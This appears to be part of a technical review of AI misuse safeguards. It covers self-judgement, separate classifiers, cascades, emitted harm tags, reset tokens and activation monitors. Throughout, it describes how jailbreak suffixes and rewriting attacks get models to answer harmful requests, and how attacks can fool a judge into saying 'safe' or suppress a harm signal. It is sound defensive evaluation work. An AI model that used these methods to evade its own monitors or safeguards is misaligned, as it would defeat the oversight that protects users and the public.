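The check misses 116 of the 1,000 requests (11.6%), but it misses 41% of the 22% that lead to a harmful answer, so 9.1% of the attacks succeed. A developer who multiplied 22% by 11.6% would expect only 2.6% to succeed.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two safeguards that receive the same input, and it holds for any two failures. If they occur with probabilities p₁ and p₂, then

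P(both) = p₁p₂ + ρ·√( p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂) )

Here ρ is the correlation between the two failures. It is 0 when they are independent and about 0.49 in the example. An attacker who knows about the check can look for prompts that cause both failures at once, so ρ depends on the attack as well as on the two models.

### Asking the model a second time

In self-judgement, the model gives its verdict in a separate output, and leaving the request out of the second call also removes most of the user's influence. But the same weights still produce both the answer and the verdict. Using self-judgement against jailbreaks goes back to *LLM Self Defense*, the second-call study mentioned earlier, which tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B on 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers from each model.

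GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both recognized at least 96% of the harmful answers. GPT-3.5 raised no false alarms, but Llama 2 flagged 42% of its own harmless answers, including one about opening a spreadsheet, when the yes-or-no question came before the text. It flagged 9% when the question came after the text. An end tag also follows the text it describes, so it may have the same advantage.

This test was fairly easy. The researchers hand-picked clearly harmful answers from Llama 2, couldn't get an optimised-suffix attack to work, and didn't try to fool the judge.

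A model can often recognize an attack and still answer it, so a second call that asks it to judge the request can help. *Why Not Act on What You Know?* (Ding, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5 7B on 500 disguised harmful requests. The model identified 84% as harmful when asked to judge them, but resisted only 8% when they were sent in the ordinary way.

They also tried the method from *LLM Self Defense* on three small models against seven published jailbreaks, counting an attack as successful if the response contained no refusal phrase.

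| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success with self-judgement | General knowledge score, no defence | General knowledge score with self-judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 74% | 25% | 69% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67% | 29% | 72% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 7% | 75% | 59% |

The judges missed much more than they had in the original study. Self-judgement still let through 86% of requests disguised as programming tasks for Gemma and 82% for Qwen. The models also lost up to 19 points on a test of general knowledge, presumably because the judge blocked harmless answers.

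Ding and colleagues got better results from a single call by instructing the model to examine the meaning and structure of each request before answering it. Average attack success fell to 5% for Gemma and 1% for the other two models. So a verdict in the same context as the answer can work well against attacks that don't target it. But all seven jailbreaks were older than the defence, and none was designed to influence the examination.

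### One prompt against the model and its judge

Brown, Lin and colleagues (2024) attacked the judge in *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs*. The models they used are now old, but the study compares self-judgement with separate classifiers under the same attacks.

In each test, a model answered 100 harmful requests from a public collection, and a judge labelled the request, the answer or both as safe or unsafe. If the label was "unsafe", the user received a refusal. The judges were Llama Guard 2, three commercial moderation services and general language models. The researchers counted any final response without refusal phrases as a successful attack, so some of these responses may have been useless or even harmless.

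The researchers first tried suffixes optimised only against the answering model. With such a suffix, Vicuna 7B, a small open model, answered 95% of the 100 harmful requests. But when they asked Vicuna to judge the same requests, suffix included, it labelled all of them unsafe. The suffix overcame Vicuna's refusals without affecting its ability to recognise a harmful request.

The moderation services did badly even though the suffix wasn't aimed at them. The accuracy scores in the paper imply that Microsoft's Azure service flagged 72 of the 100 requests without the suffix and only 3 with it. OpenAI's service flagged only 10 without the suffix and 7 with it, so the suffix was not the main reason it missed so many. It may not have been designed to detect requests of this kind, since moderation services often concentrate on categories such as hate speech and threats.

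#### Suffixes aimed at both

The researchers then searched for suffixes that would make Vicuna both answer and judge the exchange safe. They tried several ways of balancing the two goals. The following table shows the results for three of the suffixes when the judge received both the request and the answer. Each number is the share of the 100 requests that ended in an unblocked answer.

| Judge | Suffix A | Suffix B | Suffix C |
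|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 43% | 30% |
| Vicuna | 49% | 21% | 2% |
| GPT-4 | 1% | 10% | 1% |
| Perspective (moderation service) | 47% | 30% | 18% |
| Azure (moderation service) | 57% | 42% | 28% |
| OpenAI (moderation service) | 57% | 43% | 30% |

With suffix A, Vicuna answered 57% of the requests. When it also judged the exchanges, it missed 49 of those 57 answers, or 86%:

0.57 × 0.86 ≈ 0.49

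Using a different model to judge the answers is not enough protection on its own. GPT-4 and the Azure and OpenAI services were all different from Vicuna, the model that answered. GPT-4 missed only one of the 57, or about 2%, which left the attacker with a success rate of 1%, but the Azure and OpenAI services missed all 57.

GPT-4 was also a much stronger model than Vicuna, and the search had optimised the suffix on Vicuna's weights, not GPT-4's. We can't tell how much of the difference between 49% and 1% came from using a separate judge, how much from GPT-4's greater ability and how much from which model the suffix targeted. A fairer experiment would use two judges of equal ability and optimise a suffix against each.

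The result for Llama Guard 2 comes closest to this. It missed 12 of 72 harmful answers (17%). The researchers had apparently optimised a suffix against it, since Vicuna answered 72% of the requests in this test instead of 57%. This suggests that a separate classifier can be harder to fool than a self-judge even when it is the target, but the evidence is weak because Llama Guard 2 was trained specifically for the task and results varied a lot between suffixes. When the researchers attacked Llama 2 as both model and judge with three different pairs of joined suffixes, the success rate ranged from 20% to 44%.

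Aiming at two targets also made the suffixes less effective at getting Vicuna to answer. Vicuna answered 95% of the requests with the ordinary suffix but only 30% to 57% with suffixes A, B and C. In terms of the formula, the joint suffixes raised the chance that the judge would miss a harmful answer but lowered the chance of getting one. Even with suffix A, self-judgement cut the attacker's success rate to about half of what it was against Vicuna alone.

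An emitted signal might be easier to attack than the self-judge in these tests. The self-judge runs in a second call, where the attacker's text has to influence a new task with a new prompt around it. An emitted signal comes from the same run of the model that has just complied with the request. But training can strengthen an emitted signal, and none of these judges was trained for self-judgement. The study didn't include an emitted signal, so it doesn't show which is easier to attack.

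#### Text copied into the answer

The user can't directly address a judge that receives only the answer, which might make such a judge seem safer. To test this, Brown and colleagues asked the answering model to include in its answer a copy of text they had optimised to make the judge output "safe".

| Model and judge | Judge receives | Harmful answers | Missed by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | Answer only | 67 | 67 |
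| Vicuna | Request and answer | 80 | 21 |
| Llama 2 | Answer only | 23 | 21 |
| Llama 2 | Request and answer | 48 | 6 |

When Vicuna received only the answer, it caught all of its own harmful answers without the copied text but none with it. Giving the judge the request as well made the attack much less successful. The request exposes the judge to the user's words, but it also contains evidence of what the user wanted, and in this test that evidence helped more than the exposure hurt.

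The attack was unreliable because the model had to copy the text accurately, and Llama 2 did so only 29% of the time in the answer-only test. When the attack worked, it also affected separate classifiers. Llama Guard 2, which received both the request and the answer, missed 28 of 44 harmful answers. An end tag is vulnerable to copied text in the same way.

#### What the judges were reacting to

The study also measured false alarms on 100 harmless requests, such as how to brew coffee. The judges received only the request, which appeared alone, with meaningless punctuation, or with a suffix optimised against Vicuna.

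| Judge | Request alone | With punctuation | With optimised suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 2% | 91% | 100% |
| Llama 2 | 0% | 11% | 100% |
| Llama 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 68% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0% | 0% | 88% |
| Perspective | 1% | 19% | 100% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 0% | 69% |
| Azure | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Vicuna flagged every harmful request that had a suffix, but it also flagged 91% of harmless requests that ended in odd punctuation, so it may have been detecting strange text instead of harm. A fluent attack prompt would not trigger that reaction.

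The last column is harder to interpret. Ordinary users don't add optimised suffixes to harmless requests, so flagging these requests does little harm. Strangely, though, Azure's service flagged every harmless request with a suffix but only 3% of the harmful ones. The paper doesn't explain this result, and it is a reason not to rely on the exact numbers for the moderation services.

Later work has defeated both kinds of check. McCauley and Schulz (2025), in *Same Model, Different Hat*, report getting past a language-model judge and the model it protected at the same time. Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025), in *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, evaded six separate classifiers, in some cases with every prompt they tried.

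### Advantages of the emitted signal

One advantage of the emitted signal is that the model produces it with the whole conversation as context. A provider has to decide what to send to a separate classifier, and the copying test shows how much this choice can matter.

The emitted signal also comes from a model exactly as capable as the one that wrote the answer. Capability seems to matter a great deal for detecting misuse. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) compared specialized safety products with general models that were simply told to label prompts as harmful or harmless. GPT-4 had the best overall score, and the leading general models beat every specialized product. The best of those products used a general model, GPT-3.5, with an elaborate prompt.

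*BELLS-O* (2026) found that specialized classifiers detected as much as general models on ordinary content moderation, where the categories are stable, and were considerably faster. On inputs that an attacker had transformed, only general models combined high detection with few enough false alarms for practical use. The exception was prompt injection, where two dedicated detectors did best.

These comparisons support using a capable model as the judge, but in both, the judge ran in a separate call and didn't also have to write an answer. A general model might do worse at judging an answer it has just given. Direct comparisons of an end tag with a separate classifier are rare, though STShield includes one with Llama Guard.

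The tag's remaining advantage is that it needs little extra computation. A three-token tag adds 0.6% to the length of a 500-token answer, while a self-judge or a large separate classifier has to process the request and the answer again. Anthropic's first exchange classifier needed 50% more computation than the pair of classifiers it replaced, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A small classifier needs less computation, but it is less capable than the model whose answers it checks.

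### When a second check adds protection

A provider can use an emitted signal and a separate classifier together. If each misses 10% of harmful answers and the provider blocks whenever either raises an alarm, the formula gives a joint miss rate of

0.01 + 0.09·ρ

The two checks together miss 1% of harmful answers if their errors are independent, 5.5% if the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.5, and 10% if ρ is 1, in which case the second check adds nothing.

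Checks from different companies can still have a high ρ. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often different checks missed the same actions by AI agents, such as deleting a production database. The checks were 174 text patterns and four language-model judges, three from Anthropic and one listed as GPT-5.5. The test included 560 actions that the checks should have blocked.

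| Pair of checks | Miss rates separately | Joint miss rate if independent | Actual joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Text patterns and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The value of ρ for the two language models is about 0.43. Yang also expresses the joint miss rate as a number of independent checks:

n = ln(P_joint) / ln(g)

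Here g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. The value of n is ln(0.052)/ln(0.105), or about 1.3, for the two language models, and about 2.1 for the text patterns combined with a language model. Adding a second language model therefore helped about a third as much as adding an independent check would, while adding the text patterns helped as much as a full independent check.

All six pairs of language models made correlated errors, including the pairs whose models came from different companies. Some actions were probably hard for any model to judge. Yang estimates that difficulty accounts for between 32% and 62% of the correlation, depending on how it is measured, so we can't tell from the data whether the models also share a more specific weakness.

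A check's own accuracy didn't predict how much it would add to a combination of checks. Yang tried an extra set of patterns for cloud services, which reduced the patterns' overall miss rate by a fifth, but the language models in combination were already catching every additional action. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of the actions on its own, yet it caught a few that groups of three language models had let through.

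The actions in this test did not come from an attacker trying to evade the checks. Text patterns are easy to avoid once someone knows them, and they missed 53% on a collection of actions they weren't designed for. The patterns' errors may be independent of a language model's when nobody is attacking, but an attacker can look for actions that get past both.

#### Attacking a whole stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested layered safeguards against an attacker who knew the defences. They added seven safeguards to Vicuna 7B, including a guard classifier, two probes, a filter for unlikely text and a system message that encourages refusals. They then ran an automated search for prompts that would get 100 harmful requests past them.

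Without safeguards, 74% of the attempts succeeded. The guard classifier alone reduced this to 3%, and five of the other six safeguards made no clear difference, so a separate classifier can provide nearly all the protection in a stack of safeguards. But the classifier was weaker against a second attack, in which another language model rewrote the prompts. It let through 19% of those attempts, even though the attacker had only a thirtieth of the search budget.

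The researchers removed the guard to find out how well the other six safeguards worked together. The best of them allowed 65% of attempts when tested alone. 47% of requests got past all six separately, so the researchers would have predicted the same success rate against the six together. The actual rate was 57%, so combining the safeguards gave less than half the expected improvement over the best one alone.

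Chance may explain part of the gap. Two runs of the same attack on the undefended model also succeeded on somewhat different requests, so counting only the requests that succeeded in every run gives a lower number even if the safeguards do nothing. A developer who measures each check separately and then combines the results can therefore credit the checks with a drop that is due to chance.

False alarms increased as well. Vicuna refused 8 of 100 harmless requests without safeguards and 83 with all seven, more than the 60 predicted from the separate tests. Two of the safeguards changed the system message or the request, and together they caused refusals that neither caused alone. The full stack refused 398 of the 400 harmless requests in a different set.

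Vicuna is an old model with weak safety training, and the exact figures won't apply to current systems. The method is still useful for anyone who adds a separate classifier to an emitted signal. They should test the combined system on both attacks and harmless requests, because testing the parts separately can give misleading results for either.

### Checks in sequence

The effect of two checks also depends on the rule for combining their verdicts. Suppose a low-compute check misses 2% of harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, while a high-compute check misses 5% and wrongly flags 0.1%. If their errors are independent, the results are as follows.

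| Rule | Harmful exchanges missed | Harmless exchanges blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Block if either check raises an alarm | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| Use the expensive check only after an alarm from the cheap one, and block if it agrees | 6.9% | 0.005% |

The second rule describes a cascade, which saves money because the expensive check runs on only a small part of the traffic. It also almost eliminates false alarms. But it misses more harmful exchanges than either check alone, since an attacker needs to get past only one of them. A provider that uses a cascade should therefore set the cheap check to flag even slightly suspicious exchanges.

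Anthropic's recent classifiers work this way. Cunningham and colleagues first built a cascade in which a small classifier checked every exchange and sent about 10% of them to a larger one. They set the small classifier's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of known attacks. In the next version, a probe on the answering model's activations replaced the small classifier and escalated about 5.5% of traffic. For those exchanges, the system combines the scores of the probe and the larger classifier:

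z = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier

A positive score indicates harm and a negative one harmlessness. If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −1, the combined score is 1.2. The simple cascade in the table would have let this exchange through because the classifier's score is negative. Combining the scores lets a strong score from one check outweigh a weak score from the other.

Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack both cascades, as well as the two systems compared in the previous section. The researchers counted a weakness as serious if one attack strategy obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

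| System | Computing cost compared with the earliest | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 28% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The cost savings are large and clear. The differences in robustness are less certain because serious weaknesses were so rare. The last figure comes from a single weakness in about 198,000 attempts, and at the earliest system's rate there would still have been a 12% chance of finding one or none in that many attempts. But the three newer systems together had 8 weaknesses in about 993,000 attempts, less than half the earliest system's rate. Anthropic ran these tests on its own products and changed the questions and payments between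 some of the tests.

The paid attackers found no method that worked on all eight questions against either cascade. Experts outside the payment programme did find such methods against the cascade of two classifiers, using automated tools and considerable effort.

The probe and a separate classifier made different mistakes despite similar training data. An emitted signal also depends on the answering model's activations, so it might complement a separate classifier in the same way, but Cunningham and colleagues didn't test this. A prompt might also suppress the signal without changing the activations the probe uses.

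An emitted signal could replace the probe as the first stage of a cascade. The provider could set a low threshold for the probability of "yes", because a false alarm would only trigger a second check. In Anthropic's system, only about one in 110 escalated exchanges ended in a refusal.

An attacker who suppresses the signal also prevents the second check from running. A provider can reduce this risk by sending a random sample of unflagged exchanges to the second check. If it samples 5% of them and an attacker gets 50 harmful answers past the signal, there is a 92% chance that at least one will undergo the second check. Sampling won't stop the first harmful answer, but it lets the provider discover that the signal has stopped working.

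## Training the signal to withstand attack

A provider can search for prompts that defeat its harm signal before attackers find them, and train the model to handle them. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes this method, called adversarial training, as a loop. The developer repeats the search after each round of training because the retrained model may have other weaknesses. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that training on a fixed collection of known attacks quickly fails, and that only training on attacks optimised inside the loop has produced meaningful robustness.

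To attack a harm signal, the simulated attacker has to find one prompt that produces both a harmful answer and a "safe" verdict on it. An attack that only gets past the model's refusal might leave the verdict correct, and training on it would then improve the signal little.

### How STShield works

*STShield* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to an end tag. The model writes its answer, then the end-of-text token, then one more token, either "safe" or "harm". Training combines ordinary requests with simulated attacks.

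The ordinary requests keep the model useful. Wang and colleagues had the original model answer 1,000 of them and trained the new model to give the same answers followed by "safe". If x is the request, y the original model's answer and E the end-of-text token, the loss is

L_normal = −Σ log p_θ(y, E, "safe" | x)

The simulated attacks start from 100 harmful requests and change their embeddings instead of their words. This is much faster than searching for text, so it fits inside the training loop. The software adds a small change δ to the request's embeddings e and adjusts it to minimise

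L_attack = −log p_θ(t, E, "safe" | e + δ)

Here t is text that agrees to the harmful request. Because the target sequence ends in "safe", the search attacks the tag as well as the refusal. Suppose the model gives t a probability of 0.5 and then "safe" a probability of 0.01. Ignoring the end-of-text token, the loss is 0.7 + 4.6 = 5.3. Making t certain would reduce the loss by only 0.7, while raising the probability of "safe" to 0.5 would reduce it by 3.9, so the search can lower the loss more by changing the tag.

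The search takes eight steps, each of which changes every number in δ by 0.001 in the direction that lowers the loss:

δ ← δ − 0.001 · sign(∇_δ L_attack)

The paper prints a plus sign in this formula, presumably by mistake, since that would raise the loss.

These attacks often fail, so the software has to label the results. The model writes an answer y′ to the altered request, and a program checks whether the attack succeeded. The correct tag d is "harm" if it did and "safe" if it didn't. Without this step, the model would learn to mark its own refusals as harmful. The model then trains on

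L_adv = −Σ log p_θ(y′, E, d | e + δ)

This loss covers the whole answer as well as the tag, so if applied as written, it makes the model more likely to repeat a harmful answer under the same attack. The developer could avoid this by applying the loss only to the tag.

When the model is in use, the software requests the tag instead of relying on the model to add it. If the answer ends normally, the software reads the next token. If the answer hits a length limit, the software adds the end-of-text token and reads the tag. In one of the paper's examples, the answer stops in the middle of a word and the tag is still "harm". As with any verdict the reader requests, the user can't make the model leave out the tag but can change the tag's probability, so the tag also needs the adversarial training.

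If the tag is "harm", the software replaces the answer with a fixed refusal. The check added at most 0.03 seconds to answers that took under two seconds. Llama Guard added up to 0.08 seconds.

### How STShield performed

Wang and colleagues tested the method on Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 7B, using 50 harmful requests and five automated attacks. AmpleGCG and AdvPrompter add text to a request, while the other three rewrite the whole prompt. They counted an attack as successful if the final response contained no refusal phrase.

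| Attack | Vicuna, no defence | Vicuna with Llama Guard | Vicuna with STShield | Llama 2, no defence | Llama 2 with Llama Guard | Llama 2 with STShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmpleGCG | 100% | 100% | 30% | 100% | 100% | 12% |
| AdvPrompter | 100% | 98% | 34% | 98% | 96% | 0% |
| PAIR | 36% | 38% | 18% | 18% | 38% | 2% |
| TAP | 28% | 58% | 22% | 18% | 2% | 2% |
| LLM-Fuzzer | 78% | 62% | 28% | 6% | 0% | 10% |

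STShield made the largest difference against AmpleGCG and AdvPrompter. The smaller differences in the table are unreliable, partly because with 50 requests, each one changes the result by two points. The TAP attack must also have gone differently in the tests on Vicuna with and without Llama Guard, because it succeeded twice as often with Llama Guard, which can only block answers.

Both models date from 2023. The tests probably didn't include an attack on the tag. The paper calls all five attacks adaptive but doesn't report that any searched for a prompt that would produce "safe". The simulated attacker used in training may therefore have had more information about the defence than the attackers in the tests.

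#### What the tag learned

Wang and colleagues also used refusal phrases to label the training examples. They labelled an answer to a harmful request "harm" if it contained no such phrase, even if the answer was useless or harmless. The model may therefore have learned to tag harmful requests that it did not refuse, instead of harmful answers. This method would mislabel first aid advice given in reply to an alarming question about poisons, as well as a dangerous answer that contained an apology.

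A second set of results supports this suspicion. For Llama 2, Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge whether each attack had worked. Without a defence, GPT-4 put AmpleGCG's success rate at 50% instead of 100%, and AdvPrompter's at 20% instead of 98%. GPT-4 therefore judged most of AdvPrompter's apparent successes harmless. With STShield, every response to AdvPrompter contained a refusal phrase, so the system had probably blocked many harmless answers. Some of the change could also come from the model refusing more often after training.

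Checking for refusal phrases also makes the comparison with Llama Guard unfair, because the test counts an attack as successful when Llama Guard correctly passes a useless answer. When GPT-4 judged the answers, Llama Guard cut AmpleGCG's success rate from 50% to 26%, but the table shows no improvement.

STShield still did better when GPT-4 judged the answers, reducing the success rates of both AmpleGCG and AdvPrompter to 0%. The tag therefore stopped the harmful answers, whatever it had learned to recognise. But the test used only 50 requests, so the true rate could be almost 6%.

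#### What the adversarial loss contributed

Wang and colleagues tried leaving out each part of the training. They used two sets of older jailbreak prompts, one written by hand and one in Bengali.

| Training | Success of hand-written prompts | Success of Bengali prompts | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4.5% | 6.0% | 89.7% |
| Both losses | 2.4% | 0.6% | 91.4% |
| Without the adversarial loss | 4.5% | 6.0% | 89.7% |
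| Without the normal loss | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Without the adversarial loss, the defence did nothing. This is almost inevitable, because all the examples tagged "harm" are in that loss, and a model trained only on examples tagged "safe" will presumably always output "safe". To show that the simulated attacks help, the researchers would have needed to remove the changes to the embeddings but keep the harmful examples and their tags.

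The training also made the models slightly worse at ordinary conversation. On MT-Bench, which scores answers out of 10, Vicuna fell from 6.54 to 6.24 and Llama 2 from 6.26 to 6.08. The tag's false alarm rate is unknown. The share of harmless requests answered rose slightly, but this figure counts both the model's own refusals and blocked answers as unanswered, so a drop in refusals could hide some false alarms.

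Adversarial training can also protect a separate classifier against forged text. *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (2026) reports that it reduced the attack success rate from 69.4% to about 1%, but this was for the families of attack used in training.

### The reset token

STShield's tests did not show what happens when someone attacks the signal directly. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) tested such attacks on a different signal in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*. They trained small Gemma and Llama models to write a reset token when an answer became unsafe and then start again with a safe one. The software deletes everything up to and including the token before the user sees the answer.

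In the first stage of training, the model sees a request and the beginning of an unsafe answer, and learns to continue with the reset token and a safe answer. The loss excludes the unsafe beginning, so the model doesn't learn to write it. This stage had little effect, and Llama afterward used the token on only 0.2% of harmful requests.

Most of the improvement came from preference training with the same kind of loss as SecAlign. The model learned to prefer an unsafe beginning followed by a reset and a safe answer over a complete unsafe answer. It also learned to prefer keeping a safe answer over abandoning it for an unsafe one. After this training, Llama used the reset token on 49.9% of harmful requests, and its unsafe answers fell from 5.2% to 1.5%. Some of the resets were false alarms, but the models almost never reset in ordinary conversations.

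Zhang and colleagues then attacked the token itself. They assumed that the attacker had the model's weights but couldn't type the token or change its logit directly. They ran an automated search for a suffix that would produce a harmful answer while keeping the reset token's probability below about 0.7% at every position. If the model reset anyway, the search continued with a longer part of the harmful answer as its target. The search could use up to an hour of computation per request, about four times as much as the standard GCG search.

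| Attack | Gemma, ordinary training | Gemma with reset token | Llama, ordinary training | Llama with reset token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 50.4% | 11.6% | 85.0% | 2.6% |
| GCG | 77.0% | 32.0% | 62.5% | 16.5% |
| GCG aimed at the token | 82.0% | 27.5% | 73.0% | 21.0% |
| AutoDAN | 82.0% | 60.0% | 84.0% | 37.0% |

The attack on the token reduced Llama's resets to 36.5% of tests, compared with 69% under ordinary GCG. But the success rate rose by less than five points on Llama and fell on Gemma, because many of the answers without a reset weren't harmful. Brown's joint suffixes showed a similar trade-off between getting a harmful answer and fooling the judge.

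Zhang and colleagues conclude that the token is hard to optimise away, but AutoDAN's results cast doubt on this. AutoDAN rewrites jailbreak prompts in fluent language without targeting the token, yet it succeeded more often than the attack that did target the token. Combining AutoDAN's fluent prompts with a penalty for resets would be a harder test.

AutoDAN also showed that Llama could still give an unsafe answer after starting again. Llama reset in 84.5% of these tests, but 37% ended in an unsafe answer. These add up to more than 100%, so at least 21% of the tests must have ended in an unsafe answer despite a reset. If the software had replaced every reset answer with a fixed refusal, AutoDAN could have succeeded in at most 15.5% of the tests, rather than 37%.

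A reader could also use the reset token's probability, as with the red flag token. The targeted search stopped reducing that probability once it was below 0.7%, so a threshold of 0.1% might have caught some of the answers that got through. An attacker who knew the threshold could aim below it, but the search would be harder.

### Later versions of the reset token

Restarting a long answer is wasteful when only one sentence is harmful. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) describes a model that can go back to any point in its answer and replace the harmful part. *Think Twice, Generate Once* (2025) describes a method that needs no training, because the software pauses the answer, asks the model whether the text so far is harmful, and goes back if it is.

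Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, trained models to write a token that names the type of harm, then one that gives the number of tokens to delete. The software deletes that many tokens from a short buffer before they reach the user. After initial training on examples, the model is trained further on its own answers, which another language model checks to set the reward.

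| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Writes a harmless answer without a signal | +1 |
| Deletes harmful text and continues well | +1 |
| Deletes harmful text but continues badly | −0.2 |
| Deletes harmless text | −0.5 |
| Leaves harmful text in the answer without a signal | −1 |

Let q be the probability that the text is harmful, and assume the model always continues well after a deletion. Deleting the text gives a reward of 1 if it is harmful and −0.5 if it is harmless, for an average of 1.5q − 0.5. Leaving the text gives an average reward of 1 − 2q, so deleting is better when q is above about 43%. A provider worried about rare but serious harm might want a lower threshold. Changing the penalty for unflagged harm from −1 to −10 would reduce it to 12%.

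The trained models gave harmful answers to 1% to 2% of a set of harmful requests, compared with 24% to 28% for the ordinary models. When the researchers prevented one model from writing the signal, its rate rose from 1% to 18%. Most of that model's protection therefore depended on the signal, and an attacker who could suppress it would get many more harmful answers.

Sel and colleagues also repeated the earlier search for suffixes that suppress the token. It succeeded 4.7% of the time on one set of requests and 4.3% on another, the same rates as ordinary GCG. This is encouraging, since the training included no such suffixes. But the paper doesn't report how often the models still wrote the signal, so we can't tell whether the signal resisted the attack or the search was too weak. The paper also gives no result for AutoDAN, the attack that had worked best against the original token.

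The original method also did poorly in an independent test. *MetaDefense* (2025) studied models that an attacker had fine-tuned on 10% harmful data. With the reset token, attacks succeeded 13.7% of the time when the harmful requests were direct, but 42.9% to 63.5% of the time when the requests used unfamiliar templates.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test needs an attacker who knows about the signal and optimises against it. Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, call an attack adaptive if it uses the output of the monitor, or of a similar one, to create or choose its prompts. An attack that responds only to the model's refusals is not adaptive by this definition. The published tests of the red flag token don't include an adaptive attack, and those of STShield apparently don't either.

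Adapting an attack to the defence can change the result completely. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested a defence that removes injected instructions from the text a model receives. Attacks achieved notable success only after an attacking model had adapted them to the defence over ten rounds. Since October 2025, large adaptive evaluations have found that most published defences fail, including StruQ and Meta-SecAlign. Nasr and colleagues bypassed 12 defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

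But an adaptive attack isn't always the strongest one. Aremu and colleagues tested four monitors against AutoDAN, both in its ordinary form and with a reward for evading a similar monitor. One monitor was their own method, which trains the model to mark harmful answers along a secret direction in its internal activations. Each number below is the share of harmful answers the monitor missed at a 1% false alarm rate.

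| Monitor | Ordinary AutoDAN | AutoDAN aimed at a similar monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard | 88% | 79% |
| Probe without a secret | 75% | 93% |
| Activations marked in a secret direction | 68% | 37% |

Aremu and colleagues emphasise the right-hand column, where their monitor missed 37% and the others at least 79%. An attacker who knew these results would use the ordinary attack against their monitor and evade it 68% of the time, so the fairest figure for each monitor is its highest miss rate. By that measure, the secret direction still did best, but its lead over the next monitor falls from 42 points to 20.

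A fair test also needs a judge of harm that is independent of the signal. STShield used the same refusal phrases to produce its training labels and its main results. Zhang and colleagues used Llama Guard 2 to choose unsafe examples for training and again to label the answers in their safety tests. If Llama Guard 2 misses some kind of harm, the model won't learn to reset when it produces that harm, and the test won't count the failure. People should check at least a sample of the judge's verdicts, including some on answers that both the signal and the judge marked harmless, because an attack that fools both would otherwise be counted as a success for the defence.

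Finally, the test has to report the detection rate and the false alarm rate at the same threshold. Otherwise a developer could quote the detection rate at a low threshold and the false alarm rate at a high one. The harmless requests should include some that look dangerous, because *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) found that such requests greatly increase the false alarms of existing detectors.

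The model's own refusals can serve as a baseline. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless requests as the model refused. At that threshold, monitors that read the model's activations just before its reply caught 44% of harmful requests, while the model refused 32%. Part of the difference arose because the researchers identified refusals by matching phrases, which missed replies that refused in other words. Tests of an end tag should use the same baseline, because a provider gains little from a tag that flags only what the model would have refused anyway.

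## Reading the model's internal state instead of its words

A model can represent a request as harmful without its output showing this. For every token, each layer of the model computes thousands of numbers, called activations. If some pattern in these numbers differs reliably between harmful and harmless requests, the model represents harmfulness. To emit a harm signal, the model must also turn that pattern into a high probability for "yes" or for a flag token. A prompt can block this step, for instance by requiring a one-letter answer, but software that reads the activations directly doesn't depend on it.

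### Harmfulness and refusal inside the model

Earlier research often assumed that the refusal direction also represented harmfulness. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three small open models by comparing two positions in the input: the last token of the user's request, and the last of the special tokens that the chat format adds between the request and the model's answer. Refusals rely heavily on these special tokens. Without them, Llama 3 8B's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 96% to 59%.

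When the models wrongly answered a harmful request, their activations at the end of the request resembled those for other harmful requests, but their activations at the last special token resembled those for harmless ones. Harmless requests that the models wrongly refused showed the opposite pattern. Activations at the end of the request therefore mainly reflect harmfulness, while those at the last special token mainly reflect whether the model will refuse.

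Zhao and colleagues calculated the refusal direction at the last special token as a difference between averages, as described earlier. They calculated a harmfulness direction the same way from the activations h at the end of the request:

v_harm = mean(h | harmful) − mean(h | harmless)

In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between these directions averaged only about 0.1, so they were nearly unrelated.

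To find out what each direction does, the researchers added it to the models' activations on harmless requests, a technique called steering. On Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction made the model refuse up to 94% of these requests, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect on the other two models.

A second test distinguished the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction. After each request, the researchers asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and told it to reply "Certainly" or "No". A harmless request normally gets "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed that reply to "Certainly", but steering along the refusal direction didn't. For harmful requests, steering against the harmfulness direction changed "Certainly" to "No", but steering against the refusal direction didn't.

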